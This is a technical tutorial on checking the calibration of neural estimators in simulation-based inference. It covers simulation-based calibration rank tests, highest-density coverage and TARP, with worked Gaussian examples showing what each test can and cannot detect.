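# Calibration and Coverage Checks for Neural Likelihood and Posterior Estimators

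## What neural likelihood and posterior estimators are and what a check can see

Simulation-based inference is a family of statistical methods for fitting scientific models that exist only as computer programs, called simulators. A simulator turns parameters into synthetic data, usually with some randomness. Scientists want to infer the parameters from real data and to know how uncertain the answer is. In recent years they have increasingly done this with neural networks trained on the simulator's output. The networks return probabilities rather than single best guesses. Calibration and coverage checks test, from outside the network, whether those probabilities can be trusted.

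### A simulator and the quantities around it

*Simulation-Based Inference*, a practical guide by Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), works through an example from psychology. A person chooses between two options, and the experimenter records the choice and the reaction time. The simulator, a drift-diffusion model, adds up noisy evidence for one option or the other until the total reaches a boundary, at which point the simulated person responds. It has five parameters: how fast the total drifts, how far apart the boundaries start, how biased the starting point is, how much time goes to seeing and moving rather than deciding, and how quickly the boundaries close in.

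Write θ for the parameters and y for the data. The prior, p(θ), is the distribution over parameters before anyone looks at the data. Here it is uniform over ranges common in the literature, such as −2.5 to 2.5 for the drift. The likelihood, p(y | θ), is the probability (strictly, the probability density) of a given choice and reaction time if the parameters have the value θ. Averaging the likelihood over the prior gives the evidence, p(y), the probability of the data under the model as a whole. Bayes' rule combines the three into the posterior, the distribution over parameters once the data are in:

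p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / p(y)

The difficulty is computing the likelihood. One run of the program follows one random path of the running total, but the probability of a response at, say, 0.7 seconds is a sum over every path that could have ended there. The simplest drift-diffusion models have a formula for that sum, but many realistic extensions do not. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) gives the example of a falling feather. If the program applies a random rotation and a random air movement at each small time step, the likelihood is an integral over all of those hidden steps, which in most cases cannot be computed. Running the program is easy, though, and each run gives a sample from the likelihood.

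### Three things a network can learn

All three kinds of estimator train on the same kind of simulated pairs (θ, y). The analyst draws θ from the prior, runs the simulator at θ to get y, and repeats this thousands or millions of times.

A posterior estimator takes in data y and returns a distribution over parameters, q(θ | y). The network is often a normalizing flow, which bends a simple distribution such as a Gaussian into a complicated one through invertible steps, so that both sampling and computing the density stay cheap. Training pushes the network to put high density on the parameters that actually produced each dataset:

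L = −E[log q(θ | y)]

where E is an average over the simulated pairs. Thiele (2026), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, shows why the true posterior minimizes this loss. With unlimited pairs, L equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true posterior to q (a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two agree) plus a constant, the average entropy of the true posterior. For a real simulator nobody knows that constant. A loss value can therefore rank two networks, but it cannot tell the analyst how far the better one still is from the truth.

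A likelihood estimator works the other way round. It takes in θ and returns a distribution over data, q(y | θ), and its loss is the same with the arguments swapped:

L = −E[log q(y | θ)]

Deistler and colleagues chose a neural likelihood estimator for the decision model. They trained it on 200,000 simulated single trials, then multiplied the learned likelihoods over the 100 or 200 trials of each simulated subject. Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026) point out in *BayesFlow 2* that the learned likelihood does not contain the prior, so an analyst can reuse it in models with other priors. To get posterior samples, however, the analyst has to run Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves through parameter space so that, in the long run, the points it visits follow the posterior distribution. MCMC can fail even when the network is good, and Deistler and colleagues show an example in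 which the likelihood network had converged well but a badly tuned chain still produced the wrong posterior. A check on the final samples tests the network and the sampler together, so it cannot show which of them caused a failure.

A ratio estimator is a classifier. It takes in a pair (θ, y) and returns a number d between 0 and 1, its probability that the pair is genuine, meaning that this θ produced this y. For counterexamples the analyst shuffles parameters and data from the same training set. The loss is the standard one for two classes:

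L = −E_genuine[log d(θ, y)] − E_shuffled[log(1 − d(θ, y))]

The best possible classifier satisfies d / (1 − d) = p(y | θ) / p(y), the ratio of likelihood to evidence. Multiplying that ratio by the prior gives the posterior density. Drawing samples from it again requires MCMC.

### Amortized and sequential training

An estimator is amortized if, once trained, it can be used on any observation without retraining. In a second example, Deistler and colleagues inferred the masses of two merging black holes from simulated gravitational-wave signals, each a pair of time series with 8,192 points. They trained a posterior estimator on 75,000 simulations, after which it could process each new signal within milliseconds. By contrast, the calibration checks for the decision model took about seven hours because each of the 200 test datasets needed its own MCMC run.

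Sequential training gives up this generality to save simulations. The analyst trains a first network on draws from the prior, applies it to the one observation of interest, and uses the resulting rough posterior to choose parameters for the next round of simulations. After several rounds, most of the simulations have used parameters relevant to that observation. This can reduce the number of simulations needed by a factor of ten or more. But if the first rough posterior wrongly excludes a region, later rounds run few simulations there, so the error can persist and is unlikely to be noticed.

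Sequential estimators are also much harder to test. Each network is valid for only one observation, so testing the method on 300 observations requires repeating the entire procedure 300 times. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) did this in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference*. Their evaluation took around 2,800 CPU-days for a method that starts over for each observation, against about 200 for an amortized one. Even then, this evaluates the training procedure and gives no definite assessment of the particular network that a scientist ends up using. They recommend amortized methods for sensitive applications, which seems right wherever the simulation budget allows. Delaunoy describes a compromise in which the analyst restricts the prior to a small region around the plausible parameters and trains a network that is amortized within that region, so that local testing remains possible.

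### What the tester has to work with

For almost any real simulator, we cannot check the network's posterior by comparing it with the true one, because the true posterior depends on a likelihood that nobody can compute. But Thiele notes that scientists sometimes use a network only for speed, in place of a slower method with an explicit likelihood, and then they can compare the two directly.

The tester can simulate as many pairs (θ, y) as compute allows and get the network's output for each. Drawing θ from the prior and then y from the simulator gives pairs with the same joint distribution as drawing y from the evidence p(y) and then θ from the true posterior at that y. In each simulated pair, θ is therefore an exact draw from the true posterior at y, even though the tester cannot compute that posterior.

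Each simulation run provides only one draw from the true posterior at its observation y. When the data are continuous, a second run will practically never reproduce the same y, so the tester cannot collect a hundred true draws at one observation and compare them with the network's. The tester has to pool draws across different observations, so most of the checks in use report an average, in which errors in opposite directions can cancel.

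Checks on simulated pairs also cannot show whether the simulator describes nature correctly. If the simulator is wrong about how people decide or how black holes merge, the training and test data share the error, and the network can still pass every such check.

### Three kinds of coverage

A 95% credible region is a set of parameter values that holds 95% of the posterior probability. Many sets qualify. The usual choice is the highest-density region, which is the smallest of them. For any simulated pair the tester can build the region C(y) from the network's output and ask whether the true θ lies inside. The three kinds of coverage average these yes-or-no answers in different ways:

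- Expected coverage is the share of hits over all pairs, with θ from the prior and y from the simulator.
- Conditional coverage, P(θ ∈ C(y) | y), is the share of hits at one fixed observation, with θ varying according to the true posterior.
- Frequentist coverage, P(θ ∈ C(y) | θ), is the share of hits at one fixed parameter value, with the data varying from run to run.

Hermans and colleagues show that expected coverage equals both conditional coverage averaged over observations and frequentist coverage averaged over the prior. It is the easiest of the three to estimate, because it only requires counting the test pairs whose true parameter falls inside the credible region. A scientist with one real dataset would usually prefer to know the conditional coverage.

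An estimator is calibrated if its expected coverage equals the credibility level, overconfident if its coverage is below that level, and conservative if its coverage is at or above it, so a calibrated estimator is also conservative. Hermans and colleagues, who found that every method they benchmarked could be overconfident, argue that overconfidence is the worse error. A region that is too small can rule out a correct theory and misdirect research, while one that is too large only fails to rule out a wrong theory. This is a good argument for a physicist who wants to exclude parameter values, but it is weaker when somebody has to act on the posterior, because unnecessary width is then harmful too.

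### A running example with a known answer

A problem small enough to solve by hand shows what each check can and cannot detect. Let θ come from N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let y come from N(θ, 1). The prior density is proportional to exp(−θ²/2) and the likelihood to exp(−(y − θ)²/2). Multiplying them and completing the square gives

exp(−(θ − y/2)²) · exp(−y²/4)

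The first factor is the posterior, a normal distribution with mean y/2 and variance 1/2 (standard deviation about 0.71). The second factor is the shape of the evidence, N(0, 2).

All three estimator types have an exact target here. For y = 2 and θ = 1, a perfect posterior estimator returns a density of 0.56, and a perfect likelihood estimator returns 0.24. The prior density at θ = 1 is also 0.24, so the ratio of posterior to prior, which equals the ratio of likelihood to evidence, is 2.33. A perfect classifier returns d = 0.70.

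The table gives the coverage of 95% highest-density regions from the exact posterior and from two faulty posterior estimators. The narrow estimator has the right mean but half the correct standard deviation, so it returns N(y/2, 1/8). The prior-only estimator returns N(0, 1) whatever the data.

| Estimator | Expected coverage | Conditional, y = 0 | Conditional, y = 4 | Frequentist, θ = 0 | Frequentist, θ = 2 |
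|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 95% | 95% | 95% | 99% | 78% |
| Narrow | 67% | 67% | 67% | 83% | 27% |
| Prior-only | 95% | 99% | 48% | 100% | 0% |

The narrow estimator is overconfident. Its region extends 0.69 to either side of y/2 instead of the correct 1.39. It misses the true value a third of the time at every observation, which is easily detected by checking expected coverage.

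The prior-only estimator has exactly the right expected coverage because its region always runs from −1.96 to 1.96, and 95% of parameters drawn from the prior fall in that range. Its coverage is wrong only at particular observations. At y = 4 the region contains the true parameter less than half the time, but observations that far from zero occur in only about one simulation in 200, and slight over-coverage near y = 0 offsets the shortfall there.

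The exact posterior has less than 95% frequentist coverage at θ = 2 because the prior pulls the estimate towards zero. This pull raises coverage when θ is near zero and lowers it when θ is far from zero, and coverage averages 95% over the prior. A correct posterior therefore does not guarantee 95% coverage at every parameter value.

The training loss ranks the three differently. With natural logarithms, the average loss is 1.07 for the exact posterior, 1.42 for the prior-only estimator and 1.88 for the narrow estimator. An estimator that has learned nothing therefore gets a lower loss than one that has the right mean but is too narrow. We can calculate the 1.07 only because this example has an exact solution. With a real simulator, the tester would see the 1.42 without knowing the lowest achievable loss.

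Suppose a network reads a theory in ordinary sentences and returns a probability that it is true. An outsider can check it using its outputs and any cases with known answers, much as with a neural likelihood or posterior estimator. The question is still whether the probabilities can be trusted, but here no simulator supplies an unlimited number of theories labeled true or false.

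## Rank tests: simulation-based calibration

A rank test takes many draws from the estimator and counts how many are smaller than the θ of a simulated pair, which is an exact draw from the true posterior. This count is the rank of θ, and if the estimator's posterior is right, every rank is equally likely. Simulation-based calibration (SBC) repeats this over many pairs to check whether the ranks are spread evenly. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) gave the method its present form in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, add "checking" to the name because the method measures miscalibration but does not correct it.

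### The procedure

To test an estimator, the analyst

1. draws a parameter θ* from the prior,
2. runs the simulator at θ* to get a dataset y,
3. draws L values θ₁, …, θ_L from the estimator's posterior at y,
4. records the rank r, the number of those L values that are smaller than θ*,
5. repeats steps 1 to 4 N times and compares the N ranks with a uniform distribution over the whole numbers from 0 to L.

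In a model with several parameters, each parameter has its own set of ranks. The analyst can also rank any other single number computed from the parameters, called a test quantity, such as a sum or a ratio.

Step 3 is quick for an amortized posterior estimator but slow for likelihood and ratio estimators, because they need a separate MCMC run for every test dataset.

Talts and colleagues use the same model as the running example to show why a single dataset is not enough to check a posterior. Suppose θ* = 0 and the simulator returns y = 2.1. The exact posterior has mean 1.05 and standard deviation 0.71, so the true value lies 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. (Their paper mistakenly gives the standard deviation as 0.5, which does not affect the argument.) A faulty program that uses variances of 10 instead of 1, in both prior and likelihood, returns the same mean with a standard deviation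 of 2.24. The true value is then about half a standard deviation from the mean, so the faulty program looks better than the correct one.

### Why the ranks are uniform

If the estimator's posterior is exact, then given y, the true parameter θ* and the samples θ₁ to θ_L are L + 1 independent draws from the same distribution. When they are sorted, θ* therefore takes each of the L + 1 possible ranks with probability 1/(L + 1). This is true for every y, so it remains true after pooling across datasets.

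Talts and colleagues reach the same result by calculation. Let p be the posterior probability of a value below θ*. Each of the L draws falls below θ* with probability p, so the rank follows a binomial distribution. Because θ* itself comes from the posterior, p is uniform between 0 and 1, and averaging over it gives

P(r = k) = ∫₀¹ C(L, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴸ⁻ᵏ dp = 1/(L + 1)

where C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose k draws out of L.

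The argument assumes that no two values are equal. If θ can only be 0 or 1, ties are common, and counting only the strictly smaller draws produces too many low ranks even for an exact posterior. Modrák and colleagues solve this by placing θ* at random among the values it ties with.

They also point out that uniform ranks are a different condition from the averaged posterior matching the prior. Averaging the exact posterior over simulated datasets does give back the prior, and several papers, including that of Talts and colleagues, treat this fact as the basis of SBC. But an incorrect estimator can also match the prior on average. Suppose a sign error in the running example makes the estimator return N(−y/2, 1/2). Across datasets −y/2 has variance 1/2, and adding the estimator's own variance of 1/2 gives N(0, 1), which is the prior. Comparing only the averaged posterior with the prior would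 therefore miss the error, but the ranks are far from uniform, with about 23% of cases in the lowest 5%.

### From quantiles to ranks

Cook, Gelman and Rubin (2006), in *Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles*, proposed the direct predecessor of SBC as a way to find bugs in statistical software. They divided the rank by L to estimate the quantile q of the true parameter within the posterior, and treated q as a continuous number between 0 and 1. They converted each q to the matching point on a standard normal distribution and summed the squares of these values, which should follow a chi-square distribution if the software is correct. They squared the values because faulty software often pushes quantiles towards both 0 and 1, and those errors would cancel in a plain average. Their first example used 20 simulated datasets with 5,000 posterior draws each. The correct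 program passed, but all the test statistics became extreme when they introduced a bug by using the total sample size in place of one group's size.

The theorem behind this method holds only as L goes to infinity. With a finite number of draws, q can take L + 1 values, including 0 and 1, which correspond to minus and plus infinity on the normal scale. With independent draws, an exact posterior gives 0 or 1 with probability 2/(L + 1). In the 2006 example, the chance of getting either value even once for a given parameter was under 1%. With 10,000 datasets and 100 draws each, about 200 quantiles would equal 0 or 1, and the test would reject a correct program.

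Simpson (2018), in *better check yo self wreck yo self*, describes how he and his co-authors on the 2018 paper ran into the problem. They were trying to compare models in two Bayesian programs, Stan and BUGS, and kept getting bad results even on models they knew worked. In the paper, they reproduce the false alarm with a linear regression that Stan fits very accurately. They solved the problem by keeping the rank as a whole number and comparing it with the discrete uniform distribution, which is exact for every L.

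### Reading the histogram

If the posterior is too narrow, θ* falls outside the bulk of the draws too often, so very low and very high ranks are too common and the histogram is U-shaped. If the posterior is too wide, θ* usually has plenty of draws on both sides, so the ranks cluster in the middle and the histogram has a hump. (Talts and colleagues write in one sentence that the ranks of a wide posterior move to the extremes, but their figure correctly shows a hump.) If the posterior is too high, most of its draws are above θ*, so low ranks are too common and the histogram slopes down from left to right. A posterior that is too low produces the opposite slope.

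We can calculate the shape of the rank histogram for the narrow estimator in the running example. The difference between θ* and the estimator's mean, y/2, has a standard deviation of 0.71, but the estimator's posterior has a standard deviation of only 0.35. Divided by 0.35, the difference is 2Z, where Z is a standard normal variable. The true parameter falls in the lowest 5% of the estimator's posterior when 2Z is below −1.645, or Z is below −0.82, which happens in about 21% of cases. The table gives the same calculation for other estimators, assuming a large number of posterior draws.

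| Estimator | Lowest 5% of ranks | Middle 10% | Highest 5% | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 5% | 10% | 5% | Flat |
| Narrow (half the correct standard deviation) | 21% | 5% | 21% | U-shaped |
| Wide (twice the correct standard deviation) | 0.05% | 20% | 0.05% | Humped |
| Shifted up by half a standard deviation | 13% | 9% | 2% | Sloping down |
| Prior-only | 5% | 10% | 5% | Flat |

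The ranks also give the coverage of intervals between posterior quantiles. The central 95% interval contains θ* when the rank is in the middle 95% of its possible values. For the narrow estimator, this gives the same 67% coverage as before.

### Bins, bands and the number of simulations

With a few hundred simulations, a histogram with one bar per rank would be mostly noise. Talts and colleagues recommend grouping neighboring ranks so that there are about 20 simulations per bin. It helps if L + 1 divides evenly into bins, so they prefer 1,023 posterior draws to 1,000. They also draw a band around the expected bar height. If the ranks are uniform, each bar's height should fall within this band 99% of the time.

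With 400 simulations, 99 posterior draws and 20 bins, the expected count is 20 per bin and the band runs from 10 to 32. The narrow estimator would put about 80 cases in each outer bin, so the tester would almost certainly notice the problem. But an estimator whose standard deviation is only 10% too small would put about 28 cases in each outer bin, which is inside the band.

The band also applies to each bar separately, so with 20 bars, about 15% of correct estimators will have at least one bar outside it. The result can depend on the number of bins too. *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit* (Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari, 2021) shows a sample of 250 values that stays within the 95% limits in a histogram with 20 bins but exceeds them in one with 50.

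Säilynoja and colleagues avoid bins by plotting the cumulative distribution F(z), the share of simulations whose rank lies in the lowest fraction z of the possible values. If the ranks are uniform, F(z) should be close to z, and the number of simulations counted in it follows a binomial distribution. The plot needs a band that accounts for all z at once, because a curve is more likely to fall outside its expected range somewhere than at any single point. To set the band, they simulate many uniform samples and find the smallest two-sided tail probability along each sample's curve. The 5th percentile of these values is γ, and the band runs from the γ/2 to the 1 − γ/2 quantile of the binomial distribution at each z. About 95% of uniform samples then stay inside the band at every z.

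Plotting the difference F(z) − z makes small deviations easier to see. For the narrow estimator, the difference rises to 0.16 near z = 0.09, crosses zero in the middle and reaches −0.16 near z = 0.91. A posterior that sits too high gives a single arch above zero. Talts and colleagues tested INLA, a fast approximation to Bayesian inference, on a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya. With 1,000 simulations, every histogram bar stayed within the band, but the cumulative plot showed a small excess of low ranks.

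Säilynoja and colleagues found their band about as sensitive as established tests of uniformity, except when the values bunched in the center. The method is therefore somewhat weaker at detecting posteriors that are too wide, but this matters less to a tester worried about overconfidence. Any plot still needs enough simulations. For the estimator that is 10% too narrow, the curve deviates by at most 0.025, which is about one and a half standard errors with 400 simulations and about seven with 10,000.

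Modrák and colleagues suggest that, for a fixed computing budget, N and L should be of the same order of magnitude. With MCMC, the analyst needs the equivalent of at least 100 independent draws per dataset anyway, to judge whether the chain has converged. Further draws add little unless there are many thousands of datasets.

Software often reduces the comparison to a p-value, which can understate a large error or exaggerate a trivial one. The SBC tutorial for sbi, a Python package for simulation-based inference, trains a neural posterior estimator on 10,000 simulations of a two-parameter Gaussian model. It then checks the estimator on 200 test datasets with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between F(z) and z. The trained network passes, with p-values of 0.24 and 0.14 for the two parameters. Shifting its posterior by about one standard deviation gives p-values below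 10⁻²⁹. Halving its variance gives 0.019 and 0.047, so an estimator with a twofold error in variance narrowly fails at the usual 0.05 threshold. With enough test datasets, even a trivial error produces a tiny p-value. The plots are more useful because they show the size and direction of the error.

### Correlated draws

The proof that the ranks are uniform requires independent posterior draws. A normalizing flow provides them, but likelihood and ratio estimators rely on MCMC, in which each draw depends on the one before. These draws tend to cluster, and θ* falls outside the cluster too often. The rank histogram then has spikes at 0 and L, which can look like overconfidence even if the chain is working correctly.

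Talts and colleagues deal with this by thinning the chain. They estimate its effective sample size (the number of independent draws that would carry the same information) and keep only about that many evenly spaced points. If a chain of 3,000 points has an effective sample size of 150, they keep every 20th point. On artificial chains, Säilynoja and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the spacing, and all three brought the false-alarm rate close to the intended 5%.

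Deviations that remain after thinning suggest that the chain is not exploring the posterior well. Säilynoja and colleagues show this with a standard model of the effects of training courses in eight schools, using 500 simulated datasets and thinning each chain from 3,000 points to 150. The true spread of effects between schools ranked too low too often because the chain could not reach the narrow region where the spread is small. Simpson adds that some broken chains are so correlated that thinning them to 100 draws is impractical. Ordinary convergence checks should come before the rank test.

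### What a pass means

A flat histogram means the estimator's computation agrees, on average, with the assumed prior and simulator. An uneven one reveals a mismatch but doesn't identify its cause. Talts and colleagues produced a clear U-shape from a correct algorithm by drawing test parameters from a prior with standard deviation 10 while the fitted model assumed a standard deviation of 1. A neural estimator would fail in the same way if the analyst trained it under one prior and tested it under a much wider one. Modrák and colleagues traced another failure to a formula in which one exponent was off by one. The resulting bias was so small that an analyst checking the results informally would probably have missed it.

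Opposite errors can cancel in this average, so an estimator can pass and still be wrong for the one dataset a scientist actually has. Modrák and colleagues prove that the posterior of a test quantity is exactly right only if its ranks are uniform within every subset of datasets. Splitting the simulations by some feature of the data would allow subsets to be tested separately, but each would contain fewer simulations, and Modrák and colleagues found this impractical unless only one subset is of interest. Posterior SBC, a later variant, focuses on datasets consistent with the one observed.

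No test on simulated pairs can show whether the simulator describes reality. To check this, Modrák and colleagues recommend methods such as posterior predictive checks, in which the analyst simulates new data from the fitted model and compares them with the real data.

A pass also doesn't show that the estimator has learned anything from the data. The prior-only estimator has perfectly uniform ranks for θ, although its ranks can be non-uniform for test quantities that also depend on the data. Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev (2025), in *Simulations in Statistical Workflows*, recommend choosing the sharpest of the calibrated estimators, meaning the one with the smallest uncertainty regions. In the running example, that is the exact posterior rather than the prior-only estimator.

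## Coverage tests for credible regions

A coverage test checks whether 90% credible regions for several parameters at once contain the true values 90% of the time. Ranking each parameter separately does not check this.

### Highest-density coverage

Let q(θ | y) be the estimator's posterior density and Θ(1 − α, y) its highest-density region at credibility level 1 − α. This region consists of all parameter values whose density exceeds some threshold, set so that the region holds a share 1 − α of the estimator's probability. Hermans and colleagues write its expected coverage as

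E[ 1(θ ∈ Θ(1 − α, y)) ]

where E is the average over simulated pairs and 1(·) equals 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss.

The direct way to estimate coverage is to construct the credible region for every test pair. Hermans and colleagues did this by evaluating the density on a grid, which was feasible because their problems had at most three parameters. With 100 grid points per parameter, three parameters require a million evaluations and ten require 10²⁰. *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability* (Falkiewicz, Takeishi and colleagues, 2023) instead finds each region by solving an optimization problem.

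Posterior draws offer a cheaper route. The true parameter θ* lies inside the 90% region when at most 90% of the estimator's probability has a higher density than θ* does. The tester can estimate that share by counting draws:

1. Simulate a pair (θ*, y) and take L draws from the estimator's posterior at y, as in SBC.
2. Evaluate the density q at θ* and at each of the L draws.
3. Record f, the share of draws with a lower density than θ*.
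4. Repeat for N pairs. The coverage at level 1 − α is the share of pairs with f ≥ α.

The same N values of f give the coverage at every level. Only the order of the densities matters, so they don't need to be normalized. For a likelihood estimator, for example, the tester can use the learned likelihood multiplied by the prior.

The inequality in the last step is easy to reverse. *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023) derives the condition f ≥ α, but its printed algorithm counts the pairs with f < 1 − α. For an exact posterior, both counts give the right answer because f is uniform. For the narrow estimator in the running example, the printed version gives coverage of about 95% at the 90% level, so this overconfident estimator would look conservative.

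### Coverage as a rank test

Multiplying f by L gives the rank of the true parameter's density among the densities of the draws. Highest-density coverage is therefore SBC with q(θ | y) as the test quantity, as Delaunoy, Hermans and colleagues (2022) show in *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation*. The density qualifies because Modrák and colleagues define a test quantity as any function of the parameters and the data. The proof that ranks are uniform for an exact posterior still applies, and correlated MCMC draws still need to be thinned.

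Thiele describes each way of ranking the draws as a strategy for finding the true parameter hidden among them. If the posterior is exact, no strategy does better than chance.

### The coverage curve

The narrow estimator's 90% region extends 1.645 of the estimator's standard deviations to either side of y/2. That standard deviation is half the correct one, so the region extends only 0.82 correct standard deviations. The truth is normally distributed around y/2, so it falls inside the region only about 59% of the time. The same calculation gives 26% for the 50% region and 5% for the 10% region.

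A coverage curve plots expected coverage across all credibility levels. Hermans et al. and Lemos et al. put the credibility level on the horizontal axis and expected coverage on the vertical axis. With these axes, the curve of a calibrated estimator follows the diagonal, that of an overconfident estimator falls below it, and that of a conservative estimator stays on or above it. Swapping the axes reverses this reading, so the labels are worth checking.

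Coverage labels can be confusing. *Hybrid Neural Simulation-Based Inference for Robust Applications and Limited-Budget Scenarios* (2026) plots "observed versus expected coverage", where "expected" appears to mean the nominal level rather than an average over the prior. Its curves also show frequentist coverage at one fixed parameter value, so an exact Bayesian posterior need not follow the diagonal. Some papers write the credibility level as 1 − α and others as α.

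The coverage curve is the cumulative distribution of 1 − f, so the simultaneous band that Säilynoja and colleagues use for ranks also works here. At the 90% level, the standard error of the measured coverage for a calibrated estimator is 1.7 percentage points with 300 test pairs and 0.4 with 5,000. Neighboring points on the curve are computed from the same pairs, so a long stretch can lie on one side of the diagonal by chance.

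Highest-density coverage is more sensitive than ranking θ itself to posteriors that are too narrow, because it adds together the misses on both sides. For the estimator that is 10% too narrow, the coverage curve deviates by up to 0.05, twice as much as the cumulative plot of ordinary ranks. However, the curve does not show the direction of an error. If the estimator has the right width but sits half a standard deviation too high, its 90% regions contain the truth 86% of the time. This looks like mild overconfidence on the coverage plot, whereas a histogram of ordinary ranks would slope and reveal the bias.

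A biased estimator can pass both highest-density coverage tests and rank tests. Lemos and colleagues constructed an estimator whose mean is too close to zero, by an amount that grows with the true parameter's distance from zero. They chose the sizes of these errors so that highest-density coverage would be correct. The ordinary ranks of θ would also be uniform, because ranks that are too high for positive parameters balance ranks that are too low for negative ones.

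### TARP: regions around chosen points

Tests of Accuracy with Random Points (TARP), the method that Lemos and colleagues propose, uses regions that the tester can place anywhere:

1. Simulate a pair (θ*, y) and take L posterior draws, as before.
2. Choose a reference point θ_r in parameter space. The choice may depend on y but not on θ*.
3. Draw a ball around θ_r that extends exactly to θ*.
4. Record g, the share of posterior draws inside the ball.
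5. Repeat for N pairs. The coverage at level 1 − α is the share of pairs with g < 1 − α.

TARP is also a rank test, with the distance to the reference point as the test quantity. It needs no densities, so it also works for models that only produce samples. Delaunoy notes that highest-density coverage is not readily available for two such families, score-based models and generative adversarial networks.

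In the running example, both earlier tests are special cases of TARP. If the reference point is far below all plausible values of θ, being closer to it means being smaller, so g is the ordinary SBC rank divided by L. If the reference point is the estimator's mean, y/2, the ball is a highest-density region. The table shows the narrow estimator's coverage for these two choices and for reference points drawn from the prior.

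| Credibility level | Reference at y/2 (highest-density) | Reference far below (SBC) | References from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 26% | 18% |
| 50% | 26% | 50% | 44% |
| 90% | 59% | 74% | 71% |

In a TARP plot with random reference points, the curve of an overconfident estimator is above the diagonal at low levels and below it at high levels. Lemos and colleagues explain that when the posterior is too narrow, the truth often lies outside the bulk of the draws, so the ball contains almost none or almost all of them. When the posterior is too wide, the truth is usually near the middle of the draws and the ball contains about half of them, so the curve is below the diagonal at low levels and above it at high levels. Someone used to highest-density curves could easily misread the left half of an overconfident estimator's TARP curve as a sign of conservatism.

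TARP detected the bias that Lemos and colleagues had designed to be missed by highest-density coverage tests. They also tried it on gravitational lensing, in which the gravity of one galaxy distorts the image of another behind it. The task was to reconstruct the undistorted source as an image of 16 × 16 pixels, or 256 parameters. They chose a normal prior so that they could draw exact posterior samples, and compared these with samples from a common approximation. With 500 simulations and 1,000 draws for each, the coverage curve for the exact sampler followed the diagonal, while the curve for the approximate one visibly departed from it.

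### The theorem

Lemos and colleagues prove that TARP can, in principle, establish that an estimator is exact. They assume that the true and estimated posterior densities are continuous and that the estimated density is positive wherever the true one is. Under these assumptions, the estimated posterior equals the true one at every y if expected coverage equals the credibility level at every level and for every function θ_r(y) that assigns a reference point to each possible dataset.

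To see why, take two functions that agree everywhere except on a small group of similar datasets. Overall coverage is correct for both, so coverage within that group must be the same for both and cannot depend on where the balls are. For a very small ball, coverage equals the credibility level multiplied by the ratio of true to estimated density at the center. That ratio must then be the same throughout parameter space, and it equals 1 because both densities integrate to 1.

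The argument depends on moving the reference points for some datasets but not others. If the reference points don't depend on the data, an estimator that returns the prior can pass TARP. Highest-density regions cannot be moved this way, because the estimator's density determines where they are.

### What a finite test loses

Lemos and colleagues conclude that their test, TARP, is sufficient to prove accuracy. This is true of the theorem, but a finite run checks only a small part of what the theorem requires, so it cannot prove accuracy. The proof relies on arbitrarily small balls, and 1,000 posterior draws are too few to measure a ball that holds much less than 0.1% of the probability. *Coverage is not enough* (2026) lists as limits on TARP the finite numbers of simulations, posterior samples and reference points, and incomplete coverage of the parameter space.

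The number of simulations also limits which errors a test can detect. *Field-level inference under pressure* (2026), a cosmology paper, applies TARP to a joint posterior over four parameters with 1,205 validation simulations. At the 68% level, this gives a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a coverage error of one or two points could be mistaken for sampling noise.

The choice of reference points can also hide miscalibration. The standard algorithm draws one reference point per simulation and pools all the results into one curve. Remy, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss*, point out that over-coverage at some reference points can cancel under-coverage at others. For the estimator that sits half a standard deviation too high, coverage at the 50% level is 69% for balls around a point far below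 and 31% for balls around a point far above. Pooling equal numbers of both gives exactly 50%.

Remy and colleagues avoid this by keeping the reference rules separate. A rule ψ is a function that assigns a reference point to each dataset, and F_ψ(α) is the coverage at credibility level α under that rule. They compute

D = E_ψ ∫₀¹ (F_ψ(α) − α)² dα

where E_ψ averages over many rules. Squaring the gap before averaging prevents rules with opposite errors from canceling. Coverage under any single rule is still an average over datasets, so the rules also have to vary in how they treat different kinds of data. Remy and colleagues developed this quantity for training, but a tester could use it too, since trying another rule requires only new distances and no new simulations. The estimate of D is positive even for an exact posterior because of sampling noise, so the tester would have to compare it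 with values from simulated uniform ranks.

The ball also depends on the distance metric. If one parameter runs from 0 to 1,000 and another from 0 to 1, the first determines almost all of the distance, and errors in the second hardly affect the ranks. Thiele therefore recommends normalizing the parameters, and Lemos and colleagues rescale each one to run from 0 to 1. Rescaling may not be enough if the data determine one parameter a hundred times more precisely than another, because the distances will still vary mostly with the less certain one.

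In their Gaussian test problem, Lemos and colleagues found that the curves for the correct, too-narrow and too-wide posteriors each changed very little when they varied the distribution of reference points and the definition of distance. The curve for the biased posterior changed shape with the reference points but always showed a problem. These results are encouraging, but they cover only a few simple faults. *Robust CMB B-mode analysis with Needlet-ILC and simulation-based inference* (2025), a study of the cosmic microwave background, sensibly applies TARP to individual parameters as well as to the joint posterior.

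### Choosing between the tests

Joint tests can find errors that don't show up in one-parameter ranks. Suppose the true posterior for two parameters is normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for each and a correlation of 0.9. An estimator returns the correct means and standard deviations but no correlation. Both parameters then have uniform ranks, but the estimator's joint 50% highest-density regions contain the true parameters 59% of the time, and its 90% regions contain them 88% of the time.

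TARP is also a joint test, but pooling results across directions can hide this error. For a reference point far from the posterior, coverage at the 90% level is 82% in the direction in which both parameters increase together and nearly 100% in the direction in which one increases and the other decreases. Averaged over all directions, coverage is 91%, close enough to 90% that few testers would question it. Such distant reference points are common in practice because most points drawn from the prior are far from the posterior when the posterior is much narrower than the prior.

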